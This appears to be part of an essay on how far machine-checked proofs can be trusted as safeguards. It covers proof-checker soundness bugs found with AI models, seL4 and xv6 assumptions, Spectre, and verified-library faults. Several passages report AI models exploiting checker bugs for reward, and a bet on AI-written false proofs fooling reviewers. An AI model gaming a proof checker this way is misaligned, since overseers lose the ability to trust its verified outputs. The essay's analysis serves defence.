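Optimists can fairly reply that many faults do no damage, as with SLTI. If only one remaining fault in a hundred could disable the safeguard, the rate in this example would be one in 10,000 per new specification. If only one update in a hundred also needed a new specification, the average over all updates would be one in a million. This is a coherent route to the target, but nobody has measured what share of specification faults disable a safeguard, and the share could be much higher for faults that attackers are looking for.

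### Keeping or changing the specification

An update that keeps the old specification can only inherit errors already in it, but each change to the specification may add a new one. The table gives the probability that at least one of several changes introduces a disabling fault, assuming the changes are independent.

| Chance of a disabling fault per change | 10 changes | 100 changes | 1,000 changes |
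| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 65% | practically certain | practically certain |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | practically certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

For a safeguard with 10,000 updates, reducing the number of specification changes from 1,000 to 10 helps about as much as making each change a hundred times safer, and is probably easier. Engineers can do this by treating whatever changes often as data covered by a single proof, as in the CrowdStrike example. They can also prove that each new specification meets a few lasting requirements, so that a mistake in the details is less likely to disable the safeguard.

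Refusing all changes would be dangerous, however. WPA2's requirements were inadequate from the start, and leaving them alone would have kept every device exposed.

An update can change what a specification means without changing its text. If someone edits the definition of "too high" in another file, the sentence "the pump is off whenever the temperature is too high" stays the same but has a different meaning. On one CLEVER problem, an equivalence proof succeeded only because both specifications used the same faulty helper definition. A controller that guards updates therefore has to compare both the specification's text and every definition it depends on. Gunton found that the SP1 proofs did not record which version of SP1 they were about. He recommends pinning the versions of both the product and the reference specification, and rebuilding the proofs whenever the relevant code changes.

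## How often proof checkers accept false proofs

Optimists can allow at most a 0.5 percent chance that the proof checker or the machine model contains a disabling fault at any time in a safeguard's life. Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, three of the most widely used proof systems, have all had soundness bugs. Until recently, people found these bugs rarely and often by accident. In 2026 they began searching with AI models and found several within weeks.

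### How a small kernel protects a large system

A proof system such as Lean or Rocq (formerly called Coq) is a large program that includes libraries, an editor and procedures called tactics that search for the steps of a proof. All of these contain bugs, and the kernel is meant to prevent those bugs from causing the system to accept a false proof.

*Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025) describes HOL Light, a system for higher-order logic, as a tower of functions built on a small set of primitive operations. The programming language treats theorems as a special type of data that only these operations can create. A tactic higher in the tower may crash or search forever, but any theorem it returns was built by the primitive operations. This bottom layer has about 400 lines of code, according to *FASiM* (2020).

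In Rocq and Lean, tactics instead build a complete proof, called a proof term, and the kernel checks it before admitting the theorem. *Requirements on the use of Coq in the context of Common Criteria*, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that it is therefore not crucial for the kernel to verify each tactic's steps along the way. Users can also export a proof term and check it with a second, independently written kernel.

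A kernel can't protect against everything around it. HOL Light is written in OCaml, a language that let programs alter text after creating it. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) notes that someone could use this to edit a theorem so that it stated something other than what had been proved.

Users can also choose to trust more than the kernel. Lean has an option that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which adds the compiler and the low-level functions that the code uses to the trusted base. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a tiny, nonsensical proof of the theorem that Lean's editor marks as correct. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting up text, not in the kernel, and the security firm found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean lists reliance on compiled code as an extra axiom, and Claude's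 proof of the same theorem relied on no such axiom.

### Why one proof of False is enough

Logicians use the name False for a statement that cannot hold, such as 0 = 1. If a checker accepts a proof of False, every other statement becomes provable too. For example, multiplying both sides of 0 = 1 by any number k gives 0 = k, so any two numbers are equal.

Suppose the pump controller's memory stores "off" as 0 and "on" as 1. If the proof checker accepts a proof that 0 equals 1, then "on" equals "off", and a program that never switches the pump off provably meets the specification. Even the arithmetic is unnecessary, because anything follows from False. An attacker can therefore use any soundness bug in the kernel, even one unrelated to pumps, and can reuse the same false proof to prove every theorem they want.

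A proof of False affects only the theorems that use it, so legitimate proofs that the same kernel accepted remain valid.

### The record before 2026

Paulson, who created Isabelle, counts about one soundness error a decade in that system. Rocq has had about one a year. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* (Sozeau, Forster and colleagues, 2024) attributes Rocq's errors to the program rather than the logic behind it, which it describes as very stable. An efficient checker for that logic is complicated, and much of its code relies on unwritten conditions that later changes can easily break.

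Differences in design probably explain part of the gap. Isabelle is built in layers like HOL Light, and its logic is simpler than Rocq's. Rocq's developers also try to keep old proofs working. According to a talk description from the SPLASH 2022 conference, this is one reason Rocq's kernel had grown to 18,000 lines, 45 times the size of HOL Light's core.

The Rocq developers publish a list of critical bugs found since version 8.0, which came out in 2004. Debian's copy for version 8.20, *critical-bugs.md*, has 49 fixed bugs, six unfixed ones and one that was probably harmless. That is more than two a year, but the list includes bugs that mainly cause crashes and some that affect only a companion tool or the report of what a proof assumes. The largest group, 19 of the 49 fixed bugs, involves the machinery that evaluates expressions quickly.

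*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel throughout its release history. The Lean 4 developers extended that kernel, partly for performance, and introduced some soundness bugs. Carneiro calls this a cautionary tale about hoping to do better than an earlier system "through sheer force of will".

These rates count discoveries. To estimate how many bugs a checker contains at any moment, one also needs to know how long they stay hidden. A single change to Rocq on 23 May 2006 introduced two of the listed bugs. Developers fixed one in October 2011 and the other in January 2014, after an average of about 6.5 years. If people discover λ bugs a year, and each has been present for W years on average, then in a steady state the number of undiscovered bugs is about

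λ × W

At one discovery a year, Rocq would have had six or seven undiscovered bugs at a time. Assuming for illustration that Isabelle's bugs stayed hidden for as long, it would have had 0.65 on average, or roughly an even chance of at least one. The estimate of W, the average time a bug stays hidden, rests on only two bugs, but even if W were ten times smaller, the chance of at least one undiscovered bug would be far above 0.5 percent in both systems.

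### Accidents and attacks

For honest users, these bugs matter much less than their number suggests. For a faulty compiler to be proved correct, its developer would have to hit a soundness bug by accident during the proof. The combined mistake would also have to go unnoticed in inspection and cause errors too rarely for testing to catch. The risk ratings in the Rocq list follow similar reasoning. One bug is rated as unlikely to occur by chance, and others as requiring a specially crafted file or a malicious extension.

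Suppose one update in a hundred is wrong, its author tries to prove it correct anyway, and one such attempt in a million hits a soundness bug. The chance that the checker accepts a wrong update is then 10⁻⁸ per update, or 0.01 percent over 10,000 updates, so other sources of error would matter more.

The one-in-a-million figure does not apply if an author is looking for a soundness bug. The risk then depends on the chance that a usable bug exists and the author finds it. Once the author has found one, every wrong update can pass, however rarely honest users would have hit the bug. This can happen without anyone intending an attack. If developers train an AI system by rewarding it whenever a checker accepts its proof, a proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a valid one.

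The rate at which people have found errors in a proof checker by accident gives little evidence of the chance that it will accept a false proof, because that rate depends on how hard people looked. If they found one error a decade, the checker may have few errors, or few people may have tried to break it.

### Seven proofs of False

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of False, with tips from experts. The model found seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel and some in independently written checkers. Previously, about one a year had turned up in Rocq. The tips were better for some systems than for others, so the result doesn't establish that Lean's kernel was safer than Rocq's.

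VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with finding a bug in the check that recursive definitions terminate. A proof could exploit the bug without extra axioms or unsafe settings, and Rocq's report on the proof's assumptions showed no problem. Version 9.2.0 fixed the bug. Public records from August 2026 describe further faults in Rocq. One had no fix available (OSV, *CVE-2026-72714*), and developers had proposed a fix for another but not yet merged it (OSV, *CVE-2026-72704*).

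The empty result for Lean was misleading because the kernel already contained a soundness bug that people exploited four months later. Lutra Security's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected.

How much should a failed search reassure an assessor? Let b be the probability, before the search, that the checker contains a bug, and m the probability that the search misses a bug that is there. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a bug is

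b × m / (b × m + 1 − b)

With b = 0.5 and m = 0.5, the probability that a bug remains falls only to one in three. Lowering it to 0.5 percent would require all the searches together to have a 99.5 percent chance of finding any bug that exists. Stérin's search missed at least one. Better models will make later searches more informative for both defenders and attackers.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

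The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by three and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, one of the developers of the verified checker Candle, published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with AI assistance. The proof had no declared gaps. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did Nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

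The disproof was partly a publicity stunt, because Kumar was launching a company that uses Candle. Anyone who reviewed the disproof could find the cheat. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The Lean developers proposed a fix within an hour, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and a corrected version came out the same day. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian, contains long extracts from an account written later by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean.

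The two kernels had failed for unrelated reasons. Lean's kernel skipped a check when processing certain complicated data type definitions, so it left part of a definition uninspected. Nanoda did make that check, but the version Kumar used had a different flaw. The disproof used an expression that the old Nanoda wrongly accepted, and placed it in the part of the definition that Lean didn't inspect.

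A week before Gopinathan's report, Jeremy Chen had reported the fault in Nanoda and Bailey's project had fixed it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

An engineer could hardly have triggered the Lean bug by accident. The false proof's definition had to be sent straight to the kernel through Lean's own programming interface, because the ordinary route includes a check that would have caught it. But the bug also affected comparator, according to Lean's release notes (2026) for the corrected version. Lean's developers recommend this tool for proofs from untrusted authors. It checks the proof in isolation and confirms that its statement is the approved one.

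A week before the Collatz fix, Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026) reported another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and which did not affect comparator. By 10 August, Lean's notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) listed five soundness fixes, including the Collatz fix and the fix for Hulin's bug, and a sixth change for a possible problem. Two of the five bugs could have caused comparator to accept a false proof. The developers also added several checks that were not needed to stop any known attack.

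Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* contains a proof of False that official kernels up to 4.33.0 accepted and independently built kernels rejected. The developers have fixed that bug, and Lean's notes for a release candidate of 21 August 2026 describe another tightening of the rules for data types.

Each fix removes a bug, and a kernel that survives years of attack by strong models will deserve more trust than one that people merely used. But a checker that needed at least six soundness fixes in about a month this summer probably still had bugs at the end of it. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic, Paulson points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that for all he knows a monstrous new one will turn up tomorrow.

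### What a second kernel is worth

The Collatz case shows that choosing the right error rates to multiply matters as much as whether the kernels are independent. If an honest mistake has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a bug in either one of two kernels, and the bugs are unrelated, both kernels will accept the same false proof about once in 10¹² times. Multiplying the rates would be close to correct here, provided the two failures don't share a common cause.

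A single false proof can exploit a different, unrelated bug in each kernel that checks it, so its author needs only one usable bug per kernel. If each kernel independently has a 50 percent chance of containing such a bug, the chance that two kernels both do is 25 percent, and it would take eight kernels to bring the chance that all of them do below 0.5 percent. If the chance for each kernel were 10 percent, three would be enough. The proof's author can also test it on public copies of the kernels and submit it only once they all accept it.

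A second kernel still made the attack harder, because Kumar's proof needed two bugs instead of one, and a current copy of Nanoda would have rejected it. Using additional kernels helped more clearly with the later false proof, which only the official kernels accepted. Somebody has to keep every checker used for a safeguard up to date, so each added kernel means more updates.

Kernels that look independent may also share code or ideas. The third Lean checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had carried over the official handling of data types when writing it. Running lean4lean as well would therefore not have helped catch the error in the Collatz proof.

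### A checker with a proof of its own

People can prove that a kernel is sound instead of asking experts to examine its code. The most complete example is Candle, a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler.

In an early attempt to verify HOL Light, John Harrison proved in 2006 that its axioms and rules were sound, but he did not cover OCaml, the language in which the kernel was written. *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that Harrison's paper mentions the problem of mutable strings, and adds that the translation of the kernel's code into logic was unverified and not entirely straightforward.

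The developers of the Candle theorem prover proved that the rules of higher-order logic lead only to valid statements, that the kernel's functions follow those rules, and that compilation preserves what the functions do. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, the resulting theorem covers the whole system down to its machine code, so every fact the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. The system includes the interactive loop in which users type commands, so the guarantee holds whatever commands they type.

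The theorem in *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022) still has assumptions. The researchers proved it in HOL4, another proof system, so a soundness bug in HOL4 could have let a mistake through. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the proof has to assume something stronger than the logic it is about. The proof also relies on a model of the processor. To build Candle, users need an ordinary C compiler and a small unverified C file that connects the program to the operating system.

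The theorem also applies only to what Candle prints on a special output channel that its kernel alone controls. By default, this channel goes to the same screen as everything else, so a hostile program could print a line that merely looks like a theorem. To separate the two, users have to edit the C file to redirect the channel.

Candle's kernel would have no code for the definitions that Lean handled incorrectly, because systems in the HOL family derive their data types from simpler principles. But the large proofs of 2026 about Signal, the 123 libraries and Fermat's theorem are in Lean or Rocq, whose logics differ from Candle's. Candle can't check them unless someone translates them, and the translation would also need checking.

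For Rocq, Sozeau and colleagues have built a verified checker that covers most of the kernel's logic. It assumes without proof that every computation in that logic terminates. It also leaves the check on recursive definitions to a separate component, which is assumed to have certain properties. The bug credited to Stérin and Brossard and the one whose fix was still unmerged in August were both in that check. A verified checker that used the faulty component would have had the same problem.

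Lean's counterpart, lean4lean, is less advanced. Carneiro wrote it in Lean so that people can prove theorems about it. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 percent longer than the official kernel. Carneiro and others have proved parts of it correct, and found a soundness bug in the official kernel while doing so.

The hardest parts of the proof are unfinished. It needs some basic facts about Lean's logic, for example that an expression cannot have two genuinely different types. Carneiro once thought he had proved this on paper but later found an error, so in the 2024 account it is a conjecture again. He still believes it, and his earlier argument that the logic is consistent doesn't depend on it. By September 2026, no one had finished formalizing the complicated data types behind the Collatz bug either. This was the least verified area of lean4lean, and lean4lean had also failed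 there.

### A bet on undetected false proofs

In September 2026 two specialists bet $256 on whether a false Lean proof would fool experts within a year. The specialist who expects this wins only if an AI-written proof passes comparator and attracts public discussion, for example because it claims an important result. At least two experienced Lean programmers must look at it, and the flaw must take at least 48 hours to find. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the theorem statement.

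The bettor who expects it to happen works in formal methods and security. AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean proofs, because a program can grade them, and this kind of training regularly produces models that cheat. The bettor couldn't tell whether OpenAI had looked for all the soundness bugs it reported to Lean's developers, or whether models had found some by accident while being trained for reward. As models improve, their cheating should become harder for people to spot.

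The other bettor writes and reviews programs that extend Lean, and agrees with nearly all of this, including that AI systems will find more soundness bugs and that some will cheat. But experts can inspect a suspicious proof in many ways, and a trick that fools the kernel tends to fail other checks. Lean rejects the bad definition in the Collatz proof before the kernel sees it if someone writes it out as ordinary source code. Hacking Lean also takes unusual commands that reviewers can search for, and experts can examine an exported proof without running any of the author's code. This bettor worries most about a small trick hidden in an enormous proof, and admits to having thought less about wrongly stated theorems.

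Reviewers quickly saw through the claimed refutation of Collatz, which suggests that the second bettor is right about famous conjectures. Mathematicians would look for the idea behind any such refutation. A million-line proof for a routine update to a pump controller would get no such attention. If it did, the safeguard would depend on human reviewers again, which the checker was supposed to avoid. A loss for the second bettor would not settle much about kernels either, since a misstated theorem, which is an error in the specification, would be enough to lose the bet.

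### Checking old proofs again

Engineers can undo some of a checker's mistakes by rechecking old proofs, though this doesn't correct a wrong specification. If they store every proof, they can run them all through the corrected kernel after each fix. Any proof that relied on the bug should then fail, and the others should still pass unless the new version has also changed what it accepts for other reasons.

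Rechecking proofs with a corrected kernel limits how long a false proof can do harm. In the Collatz case, the corrected kernel came out three days after the false proof appeared, so a safeguard that rechecked everything overnight would have removed a bad update on about the fourth day. An attacker who kept quiet could have had much longer, because Lean had contained the bug for years before anyone reported it, but they would have needed to get a false proof accepted before the defenders found the same bug.

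Delaying installation helps for the same reason. Suppose defenders find bugs at a constant rate, taking 30 days on average to find a given one, and engineers hold each update for 90 days and recheck it before installing it. A false proof that relies on that bug has a probability of e⁻³, or about 5 percent, of passing the recheck. If the bug took 6.5 years on average to find, as with the two old Rocq bugs, the probability would be 96 percent. The delay therefore helps much more when defenders search hard, though an urgent repair can't wait 90 days.

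## How often assumptions about the machine and its surroundings fail

Rechecking an old proof with a corrected kernel can reveal that the proof is false, but not that it relies on a false assumption about the machine. Engineers have used, tested and attacked several verified systems for years, which gives some evidence of how often such assumptions fail.

### What seL4's proofs take for granted

seL4, the operating-system kernel whose proof took 20 person-years, has the longest record. According to *seL4*, an early account of the work, the first proof assumed that the compiler, the boot code, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a further proof that the kernel's machine code does what its C code means, which removed the compiler from this list. Trustworthy Systems'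 *The seL4 verification project* reports the same result for 64-bit RISC-V processors, but on x86-64 the proof still stops at the C code.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the current list:

- The remaining assembly code is correct. It has about 340 lines on Arm, which mainly handle entry to the kernel, exit from it and direct access to hardware.
- The hardware behaves as the model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions.
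- The code that manages the caches is correct and does not affect what the kernel does. The same goes for the buffer that speeds up address translation.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel and leave it in a correct initial state.
- The developers have identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally. They proved each condition they identified, but the proof checker can't tell whether they missed one.
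- Devices that write to memory without going through the processor are either absent or well behaved.
- For the confidentiality proof only, the model includes every channel through which information could leak. The developers state that this is false.

They also assume that the logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly, but they consider the assumptions about the machine much more likely to cause trouble. They once proved an earlier version of the boot code correct against a precise specification, so some of the remaining assumptions could probably be eliminated too.

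### Seventeen years of seL4

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in its 10,000 lines of verified code since the proof was finished in 2009, despite constant use and hundreds of tests for every change. In the same period, its developers found small defects in every class of unverified code that the verified versions rely on. This is the project's own count, but its release notes describe the faults in enough detail for others to examine them.

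In July 2024 seL4 (2024) disclosed two faults that could crash the whole system, both in configurations without a proof. One of them had been present since version 5. A program could ask the kernel to discard cached data for a memory page it could only read. The kernel accepted the request, but the Arm processor did not permit the operation, and the system halted. In November 2025 seL4 (2025) disclosed another crash, in unverified x86 configurations, that had been present since version 4.

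The faults that seL4 (2026) disclosed in July 2026 are more relevant here, because two of them affected verified configurations and were in code that the proofs assume is correct. On older 32-bit Arm processors, the kernel did not check whether memory was still in use when a program requested cache maintenance on it. Such a request on unused memory crashed the system in every earlier version. The other fault was in the code that switches between running programs on some Arm systems. It did not keep one processor register separate for each program, so one program could overwrite another's value.

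Neither fault was easy to exploit. Triggering the crash required a program with the authority to map and unmap memory, which the usual tools for building fixed seL4 systems don't give to ordinary components. But the optimists allow the shared base only a 0.5 percent chance of a disabling fault over the safeguard's life. Two known faults of this kind would use up that allowance if each had a 1 in 400 chance of disabling the safeguard, leaving nothing for undiscovered faults.

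Extending the proofs has exposed other faults. Two people independently found an error in how seL4 handled virtual machine timers while proving security properties for another Arm configuration. According to the 2026 release notes, proofs about scheduling uncovered several more faults.

### Why Spectre left the proofs intact

Spectre, which researchers made public in January 2018, is a class of attacks that exploit a feature of nearly all fast processors. When a program reaches a test whose outcome isn't yet known, the processor predicts the outcome and starts executing the instructions that would follow. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, leaving the program's memory and registers as if those instructions had never run. But data that the processor fetched in the meantime stays in its cache, a small, fast memory, so later reads of the same data are quicker.

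Suppose a program checks that a position lies within a list, reads the number stored there, which is between 0 and 255, and uses it to select one of 256 rows in a table. An attacker supplies a position beyond the end of the list, where a secret is stored. The processor predicts that the check will succeed, so it reads the secret and fetches the corresponding row before the check finishes. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but the fetched row remains faster to read than the others. An attacker who can time a read of each row can therefore identify that row, and its number is the secret.

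A proof that a program never reads past the end of its list remains true despite Spectre. The proof uses a model of what instructions do to memory and registers. That model omits instructions that the processor runs on a guess and then discards, so the forbidden read doesn't happen in it. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains that such features lie below the traditional interface between hardware and software, which has never specified how fast the hardware works. The 2013 proof of confidentiality for seL4 explicitly excluded the fine timing of the hardware. Spectre could therefore leak secrets without contradicting the theorem, because it breached an assumption already known to be doubtful. seL4 added countermeasures for x86 in version 9 and didn't have to withdraw a theorem.

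Proving that such leaks are absent requires different hardware. The kernel must either divide each hidden store between programs or wipe it before another program runs. After a wipe, it must wait until a fixed time so that the length of the wipe reveals nothing. Earlier researchers found that the x86 and Arm processors they tested had no instruction for wiping many of these stores. Sison's group and ETH Zürich have worked on a RISC-V design that has one. Sison's group is now proving that seL4 prevents timing leaks as long as the processor satisfies this new contract.

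### Where older studies found the bugs

Two studies from the 2010s looked for errors in verified software more systematically. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and looked for differences in their output. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at least once.

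CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof, also produced wrong results, but the first ones came from its front end, which had no proof. Two further bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted a 16-bit limit on a number in an instruction, so CompCert produced an instruction with a number that was too large. Its developers had assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject such instructions, and it did. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the verified middle part after about six years of processor time, although the other compilers had many bugs there.

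*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by reviewing and testing three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the proofs. One of those tools could report success after the prover had crashed. The researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols, although they spent more than eight months on the work and looked specifically for protocol errors.

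Finding all the bugs in the unverified parts is informative only because the researchers also tested the verified parts. Both studies fit what optimists and sceptics expect, that errors remain in the parts that the proofs don't cover. Fonseca and colleagues also built a tool to test the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically, so most of these assumptions were easy to test once someone thought to do it.

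### An operating system verified as machine code

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), two researchers at MIT, removed far more assumptions than the seL4 project had. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, they verified xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Their theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel running on a model of an entire RISC-V computer, so they did not have to assume that the compiler, the assembly code and the boot code were correct. The model includes eight processor cores, interrupts, power failures and a disk controller that writes to memory directly.

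AI agents wrote the proofs under the researchers' direction in 102 days, for less than $3,000 in subscriptions. The main theorem covers console output. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem only rules out wrong output, so it doesn't guarantee that anything will appear.

The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel and one in a user program. One of the kernel bugs came from a difference between the official RISC-V specification and the emulator QEMU, on which the developers had always tested xv6. Under the specification, a memory-management feature is off when the computer starts, but QEMU starts with it on. xv6 relied on the feature without switching it on, so it would have failed on hardware that followed the specification.

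Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found an error in the trusted processor model adopted by RISC-V International, the body responsible for the standard. Processors use tables to record which memory each program may access. When the model updated a table entry, it did not check whether another core had just deleted that entry, so it could restore a deleted permission. The model's maintainers agreed that this was a fault. The software that translates the model into Lean also had an error, which changed the meaning of "and" and "or" in some cases.

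The researchers noticed the first error because they couldn't finish a proof. The model allowed something that correct hardware would not do, and no correct kernel could handle it. The opposite error, leaving out something that real hardware does, is more dangerous because the proof succeeds and nobody notices.

To find errors of that sort, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small test programs on QEMU, a physical circuit board and a simulated processor, and compared the results with the model. They found 35 discrepancies. Many were harmless, but in several cases the machines did things that the model ruled out. In the model, the disk completed requests in order and every core saw each write to memory at once, but neither was always true of QEMU. The circuit board kept executing old instructions after a program had overwritten them, until it reached a special "fence" instruction.

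The researchers extended the model to allow all three behaviours and repaired the proofs. xv6 turned out to lack the fence when it started a new program, so it could have run leftover instructions from an earlier one. No proof based on the first model could have revealed this, because that model didn't allow old instructions to linger. At least one mismatch remains, because the model fixes the size and layout of the address-translation buffer and QEMU's buffer behaves differently.

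Repairs were quick once someone knew what was wrong. Fixing the model of the processor took 10.9 hours of the agents' time. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel's source code 26 times, and each update shifted addresses throughout the binary, which broke many proofs. An agent typically needed 35 minutes to restore them, and 12.2 hours in the worst case.

### Two faults around a verified zlib

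In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who later reported the Lean bug behind the false Collatz disproof, tested lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. Ten AI agents had written it in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes the test. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI model doing the testing would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The model, Claude, ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of nearly 106 million runs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two faults around it.

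The first was a missing requirement. A ZIP archive begins each file with a header that gives the file's size, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking it against the actual size of the archive. A 156-byte archive with a header that gave a size of several exabytes crashed the program. The developers had proved nothing about the part that reads archives. The theorem about compression would not have helped, because it covers only data that the program itself compressed, and an attacker would send other data.

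The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. A 64-bit integer can only go up to 2⁶⁴ − 1, after which it starts again at zero. When n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum therefore came out as 23 instead of 2⁶⁴ + 23, and the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. The program then read the file into that space and overwrote the memory after it. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the fault.

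Optimists prefer this kind of shared error because one repair removes it from every program. Until the repair, it affected every Lean program that could be made to request such a size, including those with flawless proofs. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the xv6 researchers avoided this particular assumption by proving theorems about machine code.

### The dispute over libcrux

Cryspen, a company that sells verified cryptographic software, publishes a library called libcrux. In February 2026 Symbolic Software, a firm that sells security audits, published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries. The worst was a 32-bit counter that returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, which made the software reuse values that must never repeat under the same key. The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi caused the same kind of reuse.

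Cryspen replied a week later, in a statement quoted in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*. The company said that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code and that it would be very interested to hear of one. It attributed one fault to fallback code for processors that lack a certain instruction, and another to an unverified wrapper around verified code. Symbolic Software objects that the reply left out the most serious vulnerabilities, and that Cryspen rejected its proposed fixes as a bad-faith effort and then adopted them.

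Symbolic Software then looked at the files that Cryspen described as verified and found three errors. Two were wrong specifications for ML-KEM, a key-agreement standard designed to withstand quantum computers. The program followed the standard in both places, so an attempt to complete the proof would have failed. The third was a false lemma, apparently copied from the one-bit case, which stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit into a single bit.

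A proof checker would have rejected the lemma, but none was run on it. By default, Cryspen's build system accepted the slowest proofs without checking them, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned the checks on. Cryspen's documentation still listed the module as fully verified.

Cryspen's claim can still be true if "verified code" means code whose proofs a checker has accepted, because none of the three errors is a bug in such code. But users could not tell from the documentation which code that was, and the critics are right that this defeats much of the purpose. The remedy, simple in principle, is for whoever installs an update to run every proof from the beginning, with no step assumed, and refuse the update if any check is missing.

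### What replaces an assumption

Sceptics might say that extending proofs towards the hardware only replaces one set of assumptions with another. The table shows the assumptions removed and added in three cases.

| Earlier assumption | How researchers removed it | What they assume instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The compiler translates seL4 correctly | A tool proves that the machine code matches the C code | The model of the processor's instructions is right, and so are several automatic provers, some of them less rigorous than Isabelle |
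| An operating system's assembly code, boot code and disk driver are correct | Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved a theorem about the whole binary of xv6 | The models of the processor, memory and devices match the real computer |
| Programs cannot leak secrets through timing | seL4 would divide or wipe the processor's hidden stores | The wiping instruction clears everything and finishes at a fixed time |

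Measured in lines, the exchange looks poor, because the definitions that the statement of the xv6 theorem depends on are nearly four times as long as the kernel. They consist of about 21,000 lines of processor model and 4,600 lines of other definitions, and are about as long as the trusted text behind the Signal proofs.

But the new assumptions are better. Only xv6 depends on xv6's boot code, and any update can introduce a new mistake into it. Every program on a RISC-V processor can use the same processor model, so its errors are shared, and people can test it against real machines, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did. The set of assumptions about the machine therefore shrinks in the sense that fewer are specific to one program and more can be tested.

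The seL4 developers accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people must check them by other means. The risk from these assumptions is hard to estimate. When 77 tests reveal 35 discrepancies, more tests would very likely reveal others. Nobody has counted what share of such discrepancies could disable a safeguard, so no data support a claim of less than 0.5 percent for the machine model.

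### People, institutions and adversaries

Engineers can sometimes replace an assumption about people with one about machines. seL4 keeps programs apart only if their permissions are set up correctly, and a real system has tens of thousands of permissions. Its developers therefore built tools that generate the permissions from a diagram of the system and prove that the two agree, though someone must still draw the right diagram. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the proof about the program that installs the permissions covered a model of that program but not yet its code.

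Programmers who use seL4 also rely on its manual. Sison points out that nobody has fully proved that the kernel behaves as a reader of the manual would expect, and researchers who verified part of a library for seL4 had to assume that it does. This resembles the gap between the two proofs about WPA2, except that here the researchers know about the gap and are trying to close it.

When a fault comes to light, someone has to decide whether it matters for a particular installation. Hugo V.C. (2024) asked on the seL4 mailing list whether attackers could do more with the newly disclosed faults than halt the system. Indan Zupancic found that, in one unlikely configuration, an attacker might be able to write the number 1 to a few places in memory. He thought customers usually understood their own systems well enough to judge such questions. Hugo V.C. strongly disagreed because, in his experience,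 even a program's developers often misjudge what a bug makes possible. Past incomplete repairs, including the first one for KRACK, support his view.

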